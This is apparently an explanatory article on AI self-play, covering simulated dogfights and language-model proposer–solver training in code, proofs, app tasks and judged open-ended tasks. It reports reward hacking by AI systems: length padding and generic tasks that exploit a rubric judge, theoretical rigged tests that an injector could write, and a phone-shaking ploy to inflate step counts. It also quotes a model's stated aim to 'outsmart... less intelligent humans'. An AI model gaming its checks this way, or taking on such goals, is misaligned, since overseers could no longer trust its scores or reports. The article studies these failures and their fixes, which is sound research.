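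The simulation also made aiming easier. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*, each program knew the exact state of both aircraft at all times. It inflicted damage by keeping its opponent inside a cone 3,000 feet long and one degree wide, about 50 feet across at the far end, so it did not have to decide when to fire a gun. The human pilot wore a virtual-reality headset and was spared the physical strain of tight turns, but he had to find his opponent by sight.

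These advantages involve two different functions of the simulator, generating experience and deciding the result. Perfect information made the experience unrealistic, because a pilot in real combat never has it. The head-on attacks exposed a gap in the rules that decided the result. The trials omitted the safety bubble that training rules place around each aircraft, so a near-collision carried no penalty. An officer with the call sign Animal told The Next Web, in *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020), that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed" and that the program might even have been exploiting some digital artefact that nobody had considered.

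DARPA later tested this work in real aircraft. Between December 2022 and September 2023, AI programs flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board, and eventually fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. In head-on engagements, the aircraft came within about 2,000 feet of each other, twenty times the closest distance in the simulation. The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. The flights showed that such programs could control a real fighter safely, but DARPA did not announce who won the dogfights, so the flights did not confirm the 5–0 result.

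### Practising in the real world instead

Technology journalist Timothy B. Lee draws a more general lesson in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. He was replying to a reader who argued that the real world resembles chess because it follows fixed physical laws and merely has more possible moves. On that view, an AI system could practise in a physics simulation until it far exceeded human ability at almost anything.

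Lee accepts that this works for simple physical tasks. OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a Rubik's Cube, and the hand could then turn a real one, with some caveats. But he thinks the difficulty grows rapidly once people are involved. To accurately simulate a police officer directing traffic, a computer would have to simulate the officer's brain as well as the gestures. A simulated invasion of Taiwan would depend on facts about troops, weapons and morale that computing cannot supply. Even a rocket, which has no mind, can fail in ways its designers have not imagined and so are likely to leave out of the simulator.

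Lee mainly argues that accurate simulators depend on real-world data. By 2021, Waymo's software had driven 20 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on real roads, and the company could use the real miles to check and improve the simulator. He thinks driving a simulated car is a different and probably easier problem than driving a real one, whereas a program that wins at chess on a computer has won the real game.

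Gigaflow weakens one step of this argument. Its designers filled the roads with copies of the program that had random priorities, without modelling any driver's brain, and the result outperformed systems built from recorded driving. But random priorities will not produce a police officer's hand signals, and Gigaflow was tested only in simulation, so the gap between simulated and real driving remains. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) tries to close part of that gap by training on simulated camera images, and reports that a light adjustment to the program's perception was enough for its driving behaviour to transfer to real images. That would address the lack of camera input, but not people who react differently from those in the simulation.

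Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, are more optimistic. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They expect future AI systems to gain superhuman abilities mainly from their own experience, including in the real world. The reward would come from measured consequences instead of a person's opinion of whether an action looked good. If a user asked for help getting fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked.

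This proposal avoids Lee's objection because it relies on real consequences, which cannot be inaccurate the way simulated ones can. But it gives up the quickly generated experience that made self-play practical. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need nine and a half years to match the experience Gigaflow generated in under ten days, and its early mistakes would cause real crashes. A user's fitness takes months to change, and the user cannot return to the same starting condition after a bad plan.

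Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to the reward itself in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees with Silver and Sutton about the kind of AI to expect, which he thinks will have more in common with MuZero than with today's language models. He "strenuously" disagrees that they already know, even in outline, how to make such systems follow human commands or care about human welfare. Someone has to choose which of the world's countless measurements to reward. A step count is exact but measures fitness incompletely, and an agent rewarded for steps could raise the count by persuading its user to shake the phone.

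## Self-play in mathematics and code

Mathematics and code have verifiers, which are mechanical procedures for checking an answer, but no opponent to beat. A computer can check every line of a formal proof, or run a program and check its output. Several teams have built self-play around a verifier by having one language model both invent tasks, as the proposer, and attempt them, as the solver.

### Absolute Zero, step by step

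Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built a simple version of this loop. Each task involves a short Python program, an input, and the output the program produces from it. The solver has to work out whichever part is missing. It may have to predict the output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Training starts from one trivial program, which returns its input unchanged, and then repeats these steps:

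1. The proposer sees six earlier tasks and writes a new program and input, with instructions to make them different. If the missing part is the program, it instead takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a hint.
2. The Python interpreter runs the program. The system rejects it if it crashes, uses a forbidden module (such as the ones for random numbers and the time), or gives different outputs in two runs. Otherwise, the output becomes part of the answer key.
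3. The solver receives the task with one part missing and answers it.
4. The interpreter checks the answer. A predicted output must equal the recorded one. A suggested input counts if it leads to the right output, even if the proposer had a different input in mind. A program written from examples must also work on examples the solver hasn't seen.
5. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. Training then updates the single network that plays both roles.

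To set the proposer's reward, the system has the solver attempt the task eight times. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for a valid task is

*r* = 0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1, and *r* = 1 − *s* otherwise.

| Successes out of 8 | *s* | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most, but under this formula the best result is a single success in eight. The proposer cannot reliably aim for exactly one success, however, because a task that hard will often produce none. If the solver's true chance of success is *p*, the proposer's average reward is

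(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸.

The second term removes the reward of 1 that the proposer would otherwise receive when all eight attempts fail. The average reward peaks at 0.65 when *p* is about 0.26, and falls to 0.53 when *p* is 0.125 and 0.50 when *p* is 0.5. The proposer therefore does best with tasks that the solver fails about three times in four, which are somewhat harder than the even contests that self-play produces in Go.

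### Gains, and a worrying train of thought

The team tested the trained models on human-written problems from three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The average score of a Qwen coding model with 7 billion parameters rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its coding score rose by 5 points and its mathematics score by 15.2, although it had practised only on Python programs. A smaller version of the model gained 5.7 points overall, and a larger one gained 13.2.

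Zhao and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter coding model scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model of its size trained by reinforcement learning on problems that people had collected. But that earlier model had started from the general version of Qwen. When Absolute Zero started from the general version too, it scored 46.8, against 48.6 for the model trained on 57,000 collected problems. With Meta's Llama 3.1, Absolute Zero gained 3.2 points and a method using collected problems gained 4.5. In these closer comparisons, the self-made exercises were almost as useful as the collected ones.

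The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training, since the models had already learned from a great deal of human text and code. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, doubt that such a closed loop can add much knowledge. They compare it to a person with only a Python interpreter, who could master every detail of Python without learning what real software projects contain. Zhao and colleagues tried starting their loop with programs from LeetCode, a site of coding exercises. Coding scores were higher at first but levelled off at about the same point as without those programs, and mathematics scores were lower.

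The proposer's reward had a surprisingly small effect. When the team trained only the solver and left the proposer to follow its instructions, the general Qwen model scored 45.4, a drop of 1.4 points. Hiding the earlier tasks from the proposer lowered the score by 3 points, possibly because the new tasks became less varied.

The Llama model also produced some disturbing reasoning. In one passage, its stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment" and write that the method still needs human oversight, even though people no longer have to supply the tasks. The interpreter compared only final answers, so the reward did not penalize such reasoning.

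### Proofs and conjectures

Mathematicians can write a formal proof in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer confirm that every step follows from the rules. This makes the result of an attempted proof as exact as the result of a Go game.

An early proposal, *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019), tried to supply the missing opponent as well. It describes a contest in which two versions of a proving program work on a fixed set of theorems, and the one that proves more wins. The paper explains why this would soon stop working. For example, the set might contain 100 theorems with known proofs, plus Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. Once a version can prove the 100, no small improvement will help it prove Goldbach's conjecture, so new versions will draw with the old ones. The paper therefore proposes that the programs compete on new statements that arise during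 their own searches for proofs.

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learns in a similar way to AlphaZero but has no opponent. According to a summary of the paper by the training site DAIR.AI, a language model first translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof then practised proving them through reinforcement learning, with Lean as the verifier.

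Particle News' *Nature Publishes AlphaProof, DeepMind's Verifiable Math AI Behind IMO Silver-Level Score* reports that when a problem is particularly hard, AlphaProof generates many variants of it and learns from them before answering. This step resembles a proposer's work. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which handles geometry, together solved four of the six problems. Google DeepMind (2024) announced this as the first AI result at the level of a silver medal. Nature Asia (2025) notes that AlphaProof has limitations with other kinds of difficult problem.

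*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) brings the proposer into the main training loop. It starts from expert iteration, in which a model writes many proofs, the verifier picks out the correct ones, and the model trains on those. Progress soon stalls because the remaining theorems are too hard to yield correct proofs. If each attempt at a theorem has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 100 attempts will produce a proof only about 1 percent of the time.

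Their Self-play Theorem Prover adds a conjecturer, which plays the part of the proposer. The training loop has four steps:

1. The conjecturer writes new statements, taking its inspiration from mathematicians, who often work on variants of known results.
2. The prover attempts these conjectures along with the original theorems.
3. The verifier checks every proof.
4. The prover trains on the correct proofs, while the conjecturer learns to aim for statements that the prover can only just prove.

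*Bourbaki* (2025) describes these conjectures as just beyond the prover's current ability. A variant with a 1 in 10 chance of success per attempt will almost certainly yield a proof within 100 attempts, and that proof may contain a step the original theorem needs. Unlike an opponent at Go, the conjecturer gains nothing from a statement the prover can never prove.

This arrangement has its own difficulties. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that the conjectures tend to cluster around a few topics, even when the starting statements are varied, and that training can become unstable because the problems keep changing. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) suggests another possible limit on progress. It models theorems as points in a network, where the conjecturer moves at random from a known theorem to one of its neighbours. Its first result assumes that the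 network is well enough connected. However reliable the verifier, such a conjecturer could never reach a theorem that no chain of neighbours connected to a known one.

### Breaking software in order to repair it

Wei, Sun and colleagues, most of them at Meta, applied the same idea to whole software projects. In their system, Self-play SWE-RL, one language model alternates between inserting bugs and fixing them:

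1. The bug injector receives a working project but no description of its tests. It works out how to run them and writes a script that reports which ones pass.
2. It damages the code, for instance by deleting parts of several files or undoing past improvements. It then removes or weakens some of the tests that would have revealed the damage.
3. The system checks the result by running it. The original code must pass the selected tests, and the damaged code must fail some of them. Restoring any one damaged file must also make at least one failing test pass, which shows that the file contributes to the bug.
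4. The solver receives the damaged project. The tests that the injector removed or weakened serve as its only description of what the code should do.
5. The system restores the original test files and runs them on the solver's repair. The solver earns +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.

The faulty code from a failed repair can become a new bug for the solver to fix. The injector loses 1 point for an invalid bug. For a valid one, its reward is 1.8*r* − 0.8, where *r* is the proposer's reward from Absolute Zero, so it also earns the most when the solver succeeds about a quarter of the time.

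Wei and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model this way. Its score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. They estimate the typical random error on SWE-bench Verified at about 2 points. Throughout training, the model outscored another that practised on the same projects using bug descriptions and tests from people. The benchmark problems are written in ordinary English, which the self-play tasks never used, so the model had learned something more general than how to repair its own bugs.

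When the team simply asked the injector for bugs, it mostly made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. The model learned more when the team told the injector to remove substantial pieces of code or undo changes from the project's history. Rewarding the injector for difficulty again added almost nothing over rewarding it only for valid bugs, perhaps because eight attempts give too rough an estimate of difficulty to learn from. Practising on a fixed collection of bugs from earlier runs was worse than full self-play. The model seems to benefit most from continuing to produce new tasks as it improves, even if nobody rewards it for making them the right difficulty.

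This design also lets the injector tamper with the result, because it writes the script that runs the tests and the program that reads their results. In Absolute Zero, by contrast, the interpreter works out the answer. The solver cannot gain by editing the tests, because the system restores them, and it cannot look up the original code, because the system deletes the project's history.

Wei and colleagues describe how a clever enough injector could abuse this power by writing a test that passes at random about a quarter of the time, whatever the solver does. The injector would then earn close to its maximum reward while the solver learned nothing, much as in Noam Brown's example of a setter who asks for the result of a coin flip. Requiring tests to give the same result every time would not prevent this, because a test could compute its result from the exact text of the solver's code. The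 result would then stay the same for any one repair but look random across different repairs.

A weaker injector could get stuck on a single type of problem, such as ever longer chains of moderately difficult bugs. These strategies are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues do not claim that their model discovered them, but they recommend keeping the injector close to its initial instructions and giving it a wide range of real code. They warn against taking self-play too far here, even though the tests return an exact result, whereas they would expect more self-play to bring stronger play in a two-player zero-sum game.

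### Checking where a task ends up

Many tasks that people want an AI system to do end in a changed state, such as a paid bill, rather than a proof or a program. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) uses that final state as the answer key. One of its test environments is AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps for things like payments and to-do lists. AppWorld's developers spent five months preparing its tasks and checks by hand.

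In Explorer-Zero, the proposer first explores the apps, then chooses a task and carries it out itself. The system records the resulting changes and any intermediate steps the proposer marked as subtasks. It then resets the apps and gives the solver only a written description of the task. The solver scores 1 if it makes the same changes as the proposer. Otherwise, it scores the fraction of subtasks it completed. Because the proposer has already done the task, the task is always possible if the description is accurate.

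The proposer earns a difficulty reward of 1 − |2*s* − 1|, where *s* is the solver's success rate. A task the solver completes half the time earns 1, and one it completes once in eight attempts earns 0.25. The proposer also receives bonuses for marking subtasks and for using different apps. The designers chose the weights for these bonuses, which is a modest return to reward engineering.

The table shows the share of AppWorld tasks that a 30-billion-parameter model completed after different kinds of training. R-Zero is an earlier self-play method that treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Liu and colleagues adapted it to use the most common end state instead. In Self-Challenging, a proposer that does not learn writes both the tasks and the programs that check them.

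| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 25.15% |
| R-Zero | 47.32% |
| Self-Challenging | 51.93% |
| Explorer-Zero | 59.67% |
| Human-written tasks | 62.65% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 69.20% |

Explorer-Zero came within 3 points of training on human-written tasks and beat R-Zero by more than 12, but the exact reference state does not seem to explain that lead. Without subtasks, Explorer-Zero completed 45.83 percent of the tasks, slightly fewer than R-Zero, even though it still compared the solver's work with a recorded end state. The two methods also scored almost the same on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. In both environments, Explorer-Zero did better than R-Zero only when the proposer marked subtasks and the solver earned credit for completing them.

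Subtasks let the solver learn from failure. Without them, eight failed attempts all earn 0, and the solver learns nothing. If each failed attempt were instead equally likely to complete one subtask or none, the probability of all eight earning the same reward would be only 2 × 0.5⁸, or 0.8 percent. But designers must trust the proposer to choose sensible subtasks. Liu and colleagues checked for padding and found that, with subtasks, a larger share of the proposer's actions contributed to the final task.

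The comparison of end states is exact but narrow. In AppWorld, it covers only the apps that the proposer changed and that the task description mentions. A solver that completed the task but also sent an unwanted payment through another app would still receive full marks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that the checks do not measure whether a task is safe or appropriate.

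### Wrong statements, weak tests and pointless tasks

A formal statement may not mean what the mathematician intended. Lean, for example, normally treats subtraction of natural numbers as stopping at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Two different whole numbers can't have a difference of zero in ordinary arithmetic. But if a translator writes the question of whether they can in Lean using natural numbers, a program can prove that the answer is yes by taking *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, since *a* − *b* is then 0. The proof is valid under Lean's definition of subtraction, but it doesn't answer the original question about ordinary subtraction.

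AlphaProof's training set contained about 80 formal statements for every original problem, and Lean cannot check which of them match the original. This may not matter much for training, since a mistranslated problem can still be a useful exercise, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants the original problem solved.

Tests raise the same difficulty in software. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, but its tests try only [1, 2, 3] and [4, 9]. A program that always returns the last number passes both tests but gives the wrong answer for [3, 1]. Self-play SWE-RL creates such gaps on purpose. Its injector weakens the tests, and a bug counts as valid only if some of the tests that caught it now pass, although the code is still broken. The solver's repair must then pass the original tests, but those may have unnoticed gaps. Absolute Zero partly guards against the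 problem by holding back half of the examples when the solver has to write a program, so a program that only memorises the visible ones will fail.

A task can have a correct statement and thorough tests and still not be worth solving. Zhao and colleagues found this when they tried to make Absolute Zero's tasks harder by having the proposer build new programs out of old ones. The proposer was supposed to write a program *f* that did something further with the result of an earlier program *g*, but it often wrote an *f* that simply returned that result, so that *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*(*x*). The new program was valid and the interpreter could check every answer, but the task was no harder than the old one. The team suggested penalising this shortcut but did not pursue the idea. Such a penalty would still let the proposer add some other equally pointless step.

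### Self-play without a game

These systems show that self-play does not need a game. None of them has an opponent whose loss is the learner's gain, yet the three that trained on tasks they made themselves and were tested on human-written ones all improved. The gains in software repair are evidence against the premise that real tasks lack exact results and simulations that take little compute, and they are consistent with Jason Wei's view of easily verified tasks.

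The results do much less to challenge the claim that self-play needs an exact check. The Python interpreter, Lean, the software tests and the recorded end states all provide such a check, and the designers kept to tasks where that was possible. For example, Wei and colleagues chose not to have their model write bug reports in English, partly because a computer cannot easily judge the quality of free-form text. They also doubt that prolonged self-play would improve a model's communication with people unless the model kept learning from human language.

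R-Zero's result on AppWorld fits less well with the claim that self-play depends on a crisply specified win condition. R-Zero raised the share of completed tasks from 25 to 47 percent by treating the most common end state among a solver's attempts as correct, although most of the attempts can agree and still be wrong.

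## Self-play scored by votes, rubrics and model judges

R-Zero replaces the answer key with a vote among the solver's own attempts. Other systems use a language model to grade essays, plans and research answers, which have no single correct form. A computer can always calculate these scores, but they are proxies for a correct answer or a good essay. If self-play still works with these proxies, it does not need a verifier.

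### The most common answer as the answer key

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one language model, a proposer and a solver, and no collected problems or answers. Each copy stays fixed while the other trains (*Beyond Uncertainty*, 2026). The proposer writes a question, the solver answers it several times, and the system records the most common answer as correct. When the solver trains on that question, it receives a reward of 1 for the recorded answer and 0 for any other.

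The vote also determines the proposer's reward. Let *m* be the share of attempts that gave the most common answer. According to *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, the reward is

*r* = 1 − 2|*m* − ½|.

The proposer earns a reward of 1 when half the attempts agree and 0 when all of them agree. Huang and colleagues used this loop to raise a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores by 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 points on general reasoning tests.

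Voting can produce better answers than the solver usually gives, because correct attempts all agree while wrong ones often differ. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and each attempt independently has a 60 percent chance of being right. A majority of nine attempts will be right 73 percent of the time, so the solver learns from labels that are more accurate than a single attempt. If each attempt has only a 40 percent chance, the majority will be right just 27 percent of the time, and the labels will be less accurate than a single attempt.

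Suppose the question is how many whole numbers there are from 10 to 50, including both ends. The answer is 41, but it is easy to subtract 10 from 50 and say 40. If five of eight attempts say 40, two say 41 and one says 39, the system records 40, the majority answer, as correct. Attempts that say 40 earn 1 and the two correct ones earn 0, so training makes the mistake more common. The proposer earns 0.75 for the question, since *m* is 5/8. If seven in eight attempts later say 40, its reward for similar questions drops to 0.25. The lower reward pushes the proposer toward other topics, and the mistake stays.

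A shared mistake does more damage than random errors because the label is wrong in the same way every time the question comes up. The proposer's reward makes this worse by favouring questions that divide the solver, where a vote is least reliable.

*Learning What to Practice* (2026) measured how often such labels are right. In one of its mathematics training setups, the proposer explored freely, and questions were kept according to how strongly the solver's answers agreed. After each round, the solver voted on 200 questions whose answers people had verified. The labels were right 83 percent of the time in the first round and 65 percent in the fifth. The questions may have become harder, so the drop does not prove that the solver got worse. But its average score on mathematics benchmarks also fell, from a peak of 69.5 percent in the third round to 68.0 percent by the seventh.

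The paper's own method records what caused the solver's errors and filters the labels more strictly. It raised label accuracy in the fifth round by 10 points, and its benchmark average reached 72.3 percent before it also began to fall. *Beyond Uncertainty* instead rewards the proposer for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree. This could expose a mistake that only one version makes, but not one they all share.

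### Grading against a hidden document

A vote needs answers that can match, and two good essays never will. Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a language model as the judge instead. Their proposer, solver and judge all begin as copies of the same model, but the judge never trains. Each iteration of the loop works as follows:

1. The proposer receives a Wikipedia article and a type of task, such as a summary or a plan. It runs up to three searches for related material and writes a task.
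2. The judge applies two quality gates. The task must identify its subject clearly enough for someone to look it up, and it must relate to the article.
3. The judge reads the article and writes a rubric of three to five criteria for a good answer.
4. The solver sees only the task. It searches for information and writes an answer, and repeats this for a total of eight attempts.
5. The judge gives each answer 1 for every criterion it fully meets and 0 for the rest. The answer's score is the share of criteria it meets.
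6. The proposer trains on a reward for difficulty. It then writes new tasks, and the solver trains on those with an average score between 0.2 and 0.8.

If *ḡ* is the average score of the eight answers, the difficulty reward for a task that passes the gates is

1 − 2|*ḡ* − ½|.

The proposer's reward peaks at 1 when the average score is 0.5 and falls to 0 when all answers meet every criterion or all meet none. The formula has the same shape as R-Zero's but measures something different. Suppose a rubric has four criteria. If four answers meet all of them and four meet none, the average is 0.5 and the solver can learn a great deal from the difference. If all eight answers meet the same two criteria, the average is still 0.5, but the scores are identical, so the solver can learn nothing from comparing them. The proposer earns the full reward in both cases. Kwan and colleagues acknowledge that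 an average of 0.5 maximises only the upper limit on the variance, which is reached when each answer meets all the criteria or none.

They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on eight benchmarks of open-ended tasks, including research questions, health advice and creative writing. The table shows average scores for Qwen3-8B after three iterations, and for versions where they changed one part of the method.

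| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 37.7 |
| SCOPE | 43.1 |
| SCOPE without the quality gates | 37.4 |
| SCOPE without a penalty for long answers | 32.8 |
| SCOPE with the proposer frozen after the first iteration | 40.5 |
| About 9,000 collected prompts | 41.5 |

The full method did slightly better than training on collected prompts, even though stronger models had written the rubrics for those prompts. It also scored higher with Qwen2.5-7B (34.8 to 33.4), but slightly lower with OLMo-3-7B (38.5 to 39.0).

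### Two exploits and their repairs

Without the quality gates, the proposer learned to write generic tasks that had little to do with the article. A hypothetical example is "discuss the importance of good planning". Almost any sensible answer to such a task will meet some criteria and miss others, and so get the middling score that the difficulty reward favours. The tasks also became more alike, so the solver practised a narrower range of skills and ended up performing slightly worse than when it started.

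The second exploit came from the solver. Language models that grade with rubrics tend to favour longer answers, so the solver wrote longer and longer ones. Qwen3-8B produces hidden reasoning before it answers, and the reasoning and answer share a fixed length limit. Eventually the model cut its reasoning to make room for a longer answer, and training collapsed.

To remove the incentive to pad answers, Kwan and colleagues multiply the rubric score by a number that depends on the answer's length. This multiplier is 1 up to 1,024 tokens, then falls along a smooth curve to 0.05 at 2,048. At 1,536 tokens it is 0.525, so an answer of that length that meets all five criteria scores less than a short answer that meets three, which scores 0.6. The multiplier also penalises answers that need 1,500 tokens.

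The solver also earns up to 0.5 for using the right format and up to 0.1 for searching. People chose all these numbers, as well as the difficulty limits of 0.2 and 0.8. AlphaZero avoided this kind of reward engineering, but the designers here need much of it because the judge's score is only a proxy for a good answer. Neither exploit required the agents to tamper with the scorer.

The versions without the gates or the length penalty performed about as well as the full method through the second iteration, then fell sharply behind in the third. A team that stopped after two iterations might have concluded that neither safeguard was necessary. The full method kept improving over six iterations, reaching 44.8, though the last iteration added only 0.4 points.

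Freezing SCOPE's proposer did less damage, but it removed most of the later improvement. The solver's average rubric score in training rose to 0.71 by the third iteration because the tasks had become too easy. When the proposer kept learning, the score stayed close to 0.5. But in Absolute Zero the proposer's own reward mattered little, possibly because a single network plays both roles, so the proposer still changes whenever the solver trains.

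### What the rubric contributes

The judge writes the rubric and grades answers against it. Kwan and colleagues varied the size of the model doing each job from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, while keeping the other at 8 billion. The grader's size hardly mattered, since average scores stayed between 41.5 and 42.2. A small rubric writer lowered the average by 2.8 points, but a large one raised it by only 0.5.

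One of their examples shows why. The task was to summarise the events behind a businessman's plan for a sports arena and a basketball team in Bellevue, Washington. The smallest model's criteria were key events and accurate financial details, which largely repeated the task. The 8-billion-parameter model's criteria were whether the answer mentioned the $150 million project and whether it said that the businessman had bought the team for $125,000 in 2003, and even a weak grader can check for figures and dates like these.

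A good rubric therefore replaces much of the judge's opinion with facts from a document the solver has not seen. This makes the check more reliable but still incomplete, because an answer can include every listed fact and be badly organised. The experiment also covered only the solver's training in the second iteration. The other exploits did real damage only in the third, so the experiment does not show that a weak grader would be safe over a longer run.

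GPT-5.4 mini, a different language model from the judge used in SCOPE's training, scored the open-ended benchmarks. This makes it less likely that the gains came from exploiting one judge's quirks. GPT-5.4 mini also scored the version that wrote increasingly long answers below the untrained model, so length alone did not earn a high score. Still, different language models can share a bias toward a certain style.

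*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested for such preferences with 150 examples in which an answer's length, formatting or tone might mislead a judge. Nine models had to pick the better answer in each example. Without a rubric, they were right 36 to 54 percent of the time, about the same as guessing between two answers. With a rubric, they were right 64 to 84 percent of the time. The examples were chosen to be tricky, so these results don't measure accuracy in ordinary grading. They support SCOPE's use of rubrics, but even with one, the best judge was wrong in about one case in six.

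SCOPE's results on short factual questions are stronger evidence of real improvement. A language model marked these too, but the questions have known answers, so the marks depend less on the judge's taste. Qwen3-8B's average on seven such benchmarks rose from 54.0 to 61.8, although it had practised only open-ended tasks. Some of this gain came from learning the format for searching, but the model had mastered that by the end of the first iteration, and 3.7 points of the gain came afterwards.

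Kwan and colleagues also tested whether the later gains came from better searches or better writing. They gave the first iteration's solver either the search results or the answer-writing ability of the third iteration's solver. On HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from several articles, the better searches added 3.6 points and the better writing added 0.9. On simpler factual questions, the better writing mattered more.

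By the test proposed earlier, SCOPE counts against the claim that self-play needs a crisp win condition. Its agents could game the score in at least two ways, but after the designers blocked these, the model improved on tests other than its training reward. The evidence comes only from small models, and Kwan and colleagues do not know whether the gains would hold at 32 billion parameters.

### Learning from the best and worst answers

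In *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026) also base their rubrics on documents. Their method, POP, uses medical articles for health questions, book abstracts for creative writing and general web text for following instructions. One model reads a document and writes a question and a reference answer, then writes up to 32 more answers without seeing the document. It then looks at the document and all the answers to write a rubric, and grades each answer from 0 to 2 on every criterion.

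POP then trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one and ignores the rest. This helps when the judge is noisy, because a judge that often misranks two similar answers will less often confuse the best of 32 with the worst. POP also discards pairs whose lengths differ by more than 100 words, so that the model cannot simply learn to write longer answers. The untrained model produces all the questions, answers and grades in a single pass. The model therefore cannot learn to exploit a weakness in the judge over several rounds, as SCOPE's solver did, but the questions also don't get harder as it improves.

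The gains were modest. The version of Qwen-2.5-7B that developers had already trained to follow instructions improved as follows, where the last row is its win rate against GPT-4:

| Benchmark | Before | After POP |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions | 40.4 | 41.1 |
| Creative writing | 59.8 | 62.6 |
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 70.3 | 72.3 |
| General requests (ArenaHard) | 50.1 | 53.8 |

Scores varied enough between repeated evaluations that the gains on the first three tests could be partly chance. IFEval is the most useful of the four for judging POP, because a program can check whether a response follows its instructions, such as a limit of 100 words. The base version of the model, which had no such earlier training, improved more clearly on IFEval, from 31.8 to 36.7. Training that version to imitate the reference answers did about as well, at 37.5, so the grading may have added little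 on this test.

POP was more useful on the other benchmarks, where it beat both imitation and further training on the documents themselves. Further training on book abstracts lowered the instruction-trained model's creative writing score by almost six points. Huang and colleagues describe their rubric grading as imperfect but report that the pairs it produces are mostly in the right order.

### Hints instead of a judge

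The lead author of R-Zero, Chengsong Huang, later developed a method for open-ended tasks that has no judge at all. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, have the proposer write a request together with a hint. The solver answers the request without the hint, and the system then measures how much less likely the solver would have been to write that answer had it seen the hint. For a request *q*, a hint *h* and an answer made of tokens *a*₁ to *a*_*T*, the measure is

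δ = (1/*T*) Σₜ [log π(*a*ₜ | *q*, *a*₍<ₜ₎) − log π(*a*ₜ | *q*, *h*, *a*₍<ₜ₎)],

where π is the probability the solver gives to each token after the ones before it. A δ of 0.05, typical of the examples G-Zero trained on, means that the hint makes each token about 5 percent less likely on average. If the solver already knew what the hint contains, δ will be close to zero.

The proposer gets a higher reward for a larger δ. The solver then answers the request again with the hint and trains to prefer this second answer to its original one, so it learns to answer that way without the hint. G-Zero assumes that the second answer is better, but δ measures only how much the hint changes the solver's predictions. A false hint, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, could change them a lot and make the answer worse.

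Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method approaches the best possible performance, to within an error that grows with the number of wrongly ordered pairs. They assume but do not prove that filtering by δ keeps such pairs rare. A misleading hint would break that assumption.

Even without a judge, the designers also had to guard against ways of raising the score without improving the answers. The proposer loses 0.03 for every 100 characters in a hint beyond the first 200, and it loses more if its requests resemble each other. The system discards repetitive answers and answers that are much longer with the hint than without. It also keeps only the half of the examples with lower δ, although the proposer trains to make δ large. Huang and colleagues explain that a very large δ may mean that the hint gave away the solution, or that the new answer is too far from the solver's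 usual style for stable training.

The table compares G-Zero with R-Zero on two models, averaging the results within each type of test. IFEval and the mathematics problems have exact checks, while a larger language model judged the chat responses.

| Training | Chat | IFEval | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, no self-play | 8.9 | 52.8 | 8.8 |
| with R-Zero | 8.0 | 48.0 | 14.1 |
| with G-Zero, two rounds | 8.5 | 54.0 | 11.8 |
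| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no self-play | 24.1 | 67.2 | 3.2 |
| with R-Zero | 21.7 | 64.8 | 2.7 |
| with G-Zero, two rounds | 27.9 | 68.0 | 3.7 |

On Qwen, voting brought the larger gain in mathematics, where correct answers match one another, but made the model worse at following instructions. Huang and colleagues report that R-Zero lowered this model's overall average from 33.95 to 32.59. That average counts IFEval four times, once for each of its scoring methods. If each type of test is weighted equally, R-Zero leaves the Qwen model's average almost unchanged. On Llama, R-Zero lowered all three scores.

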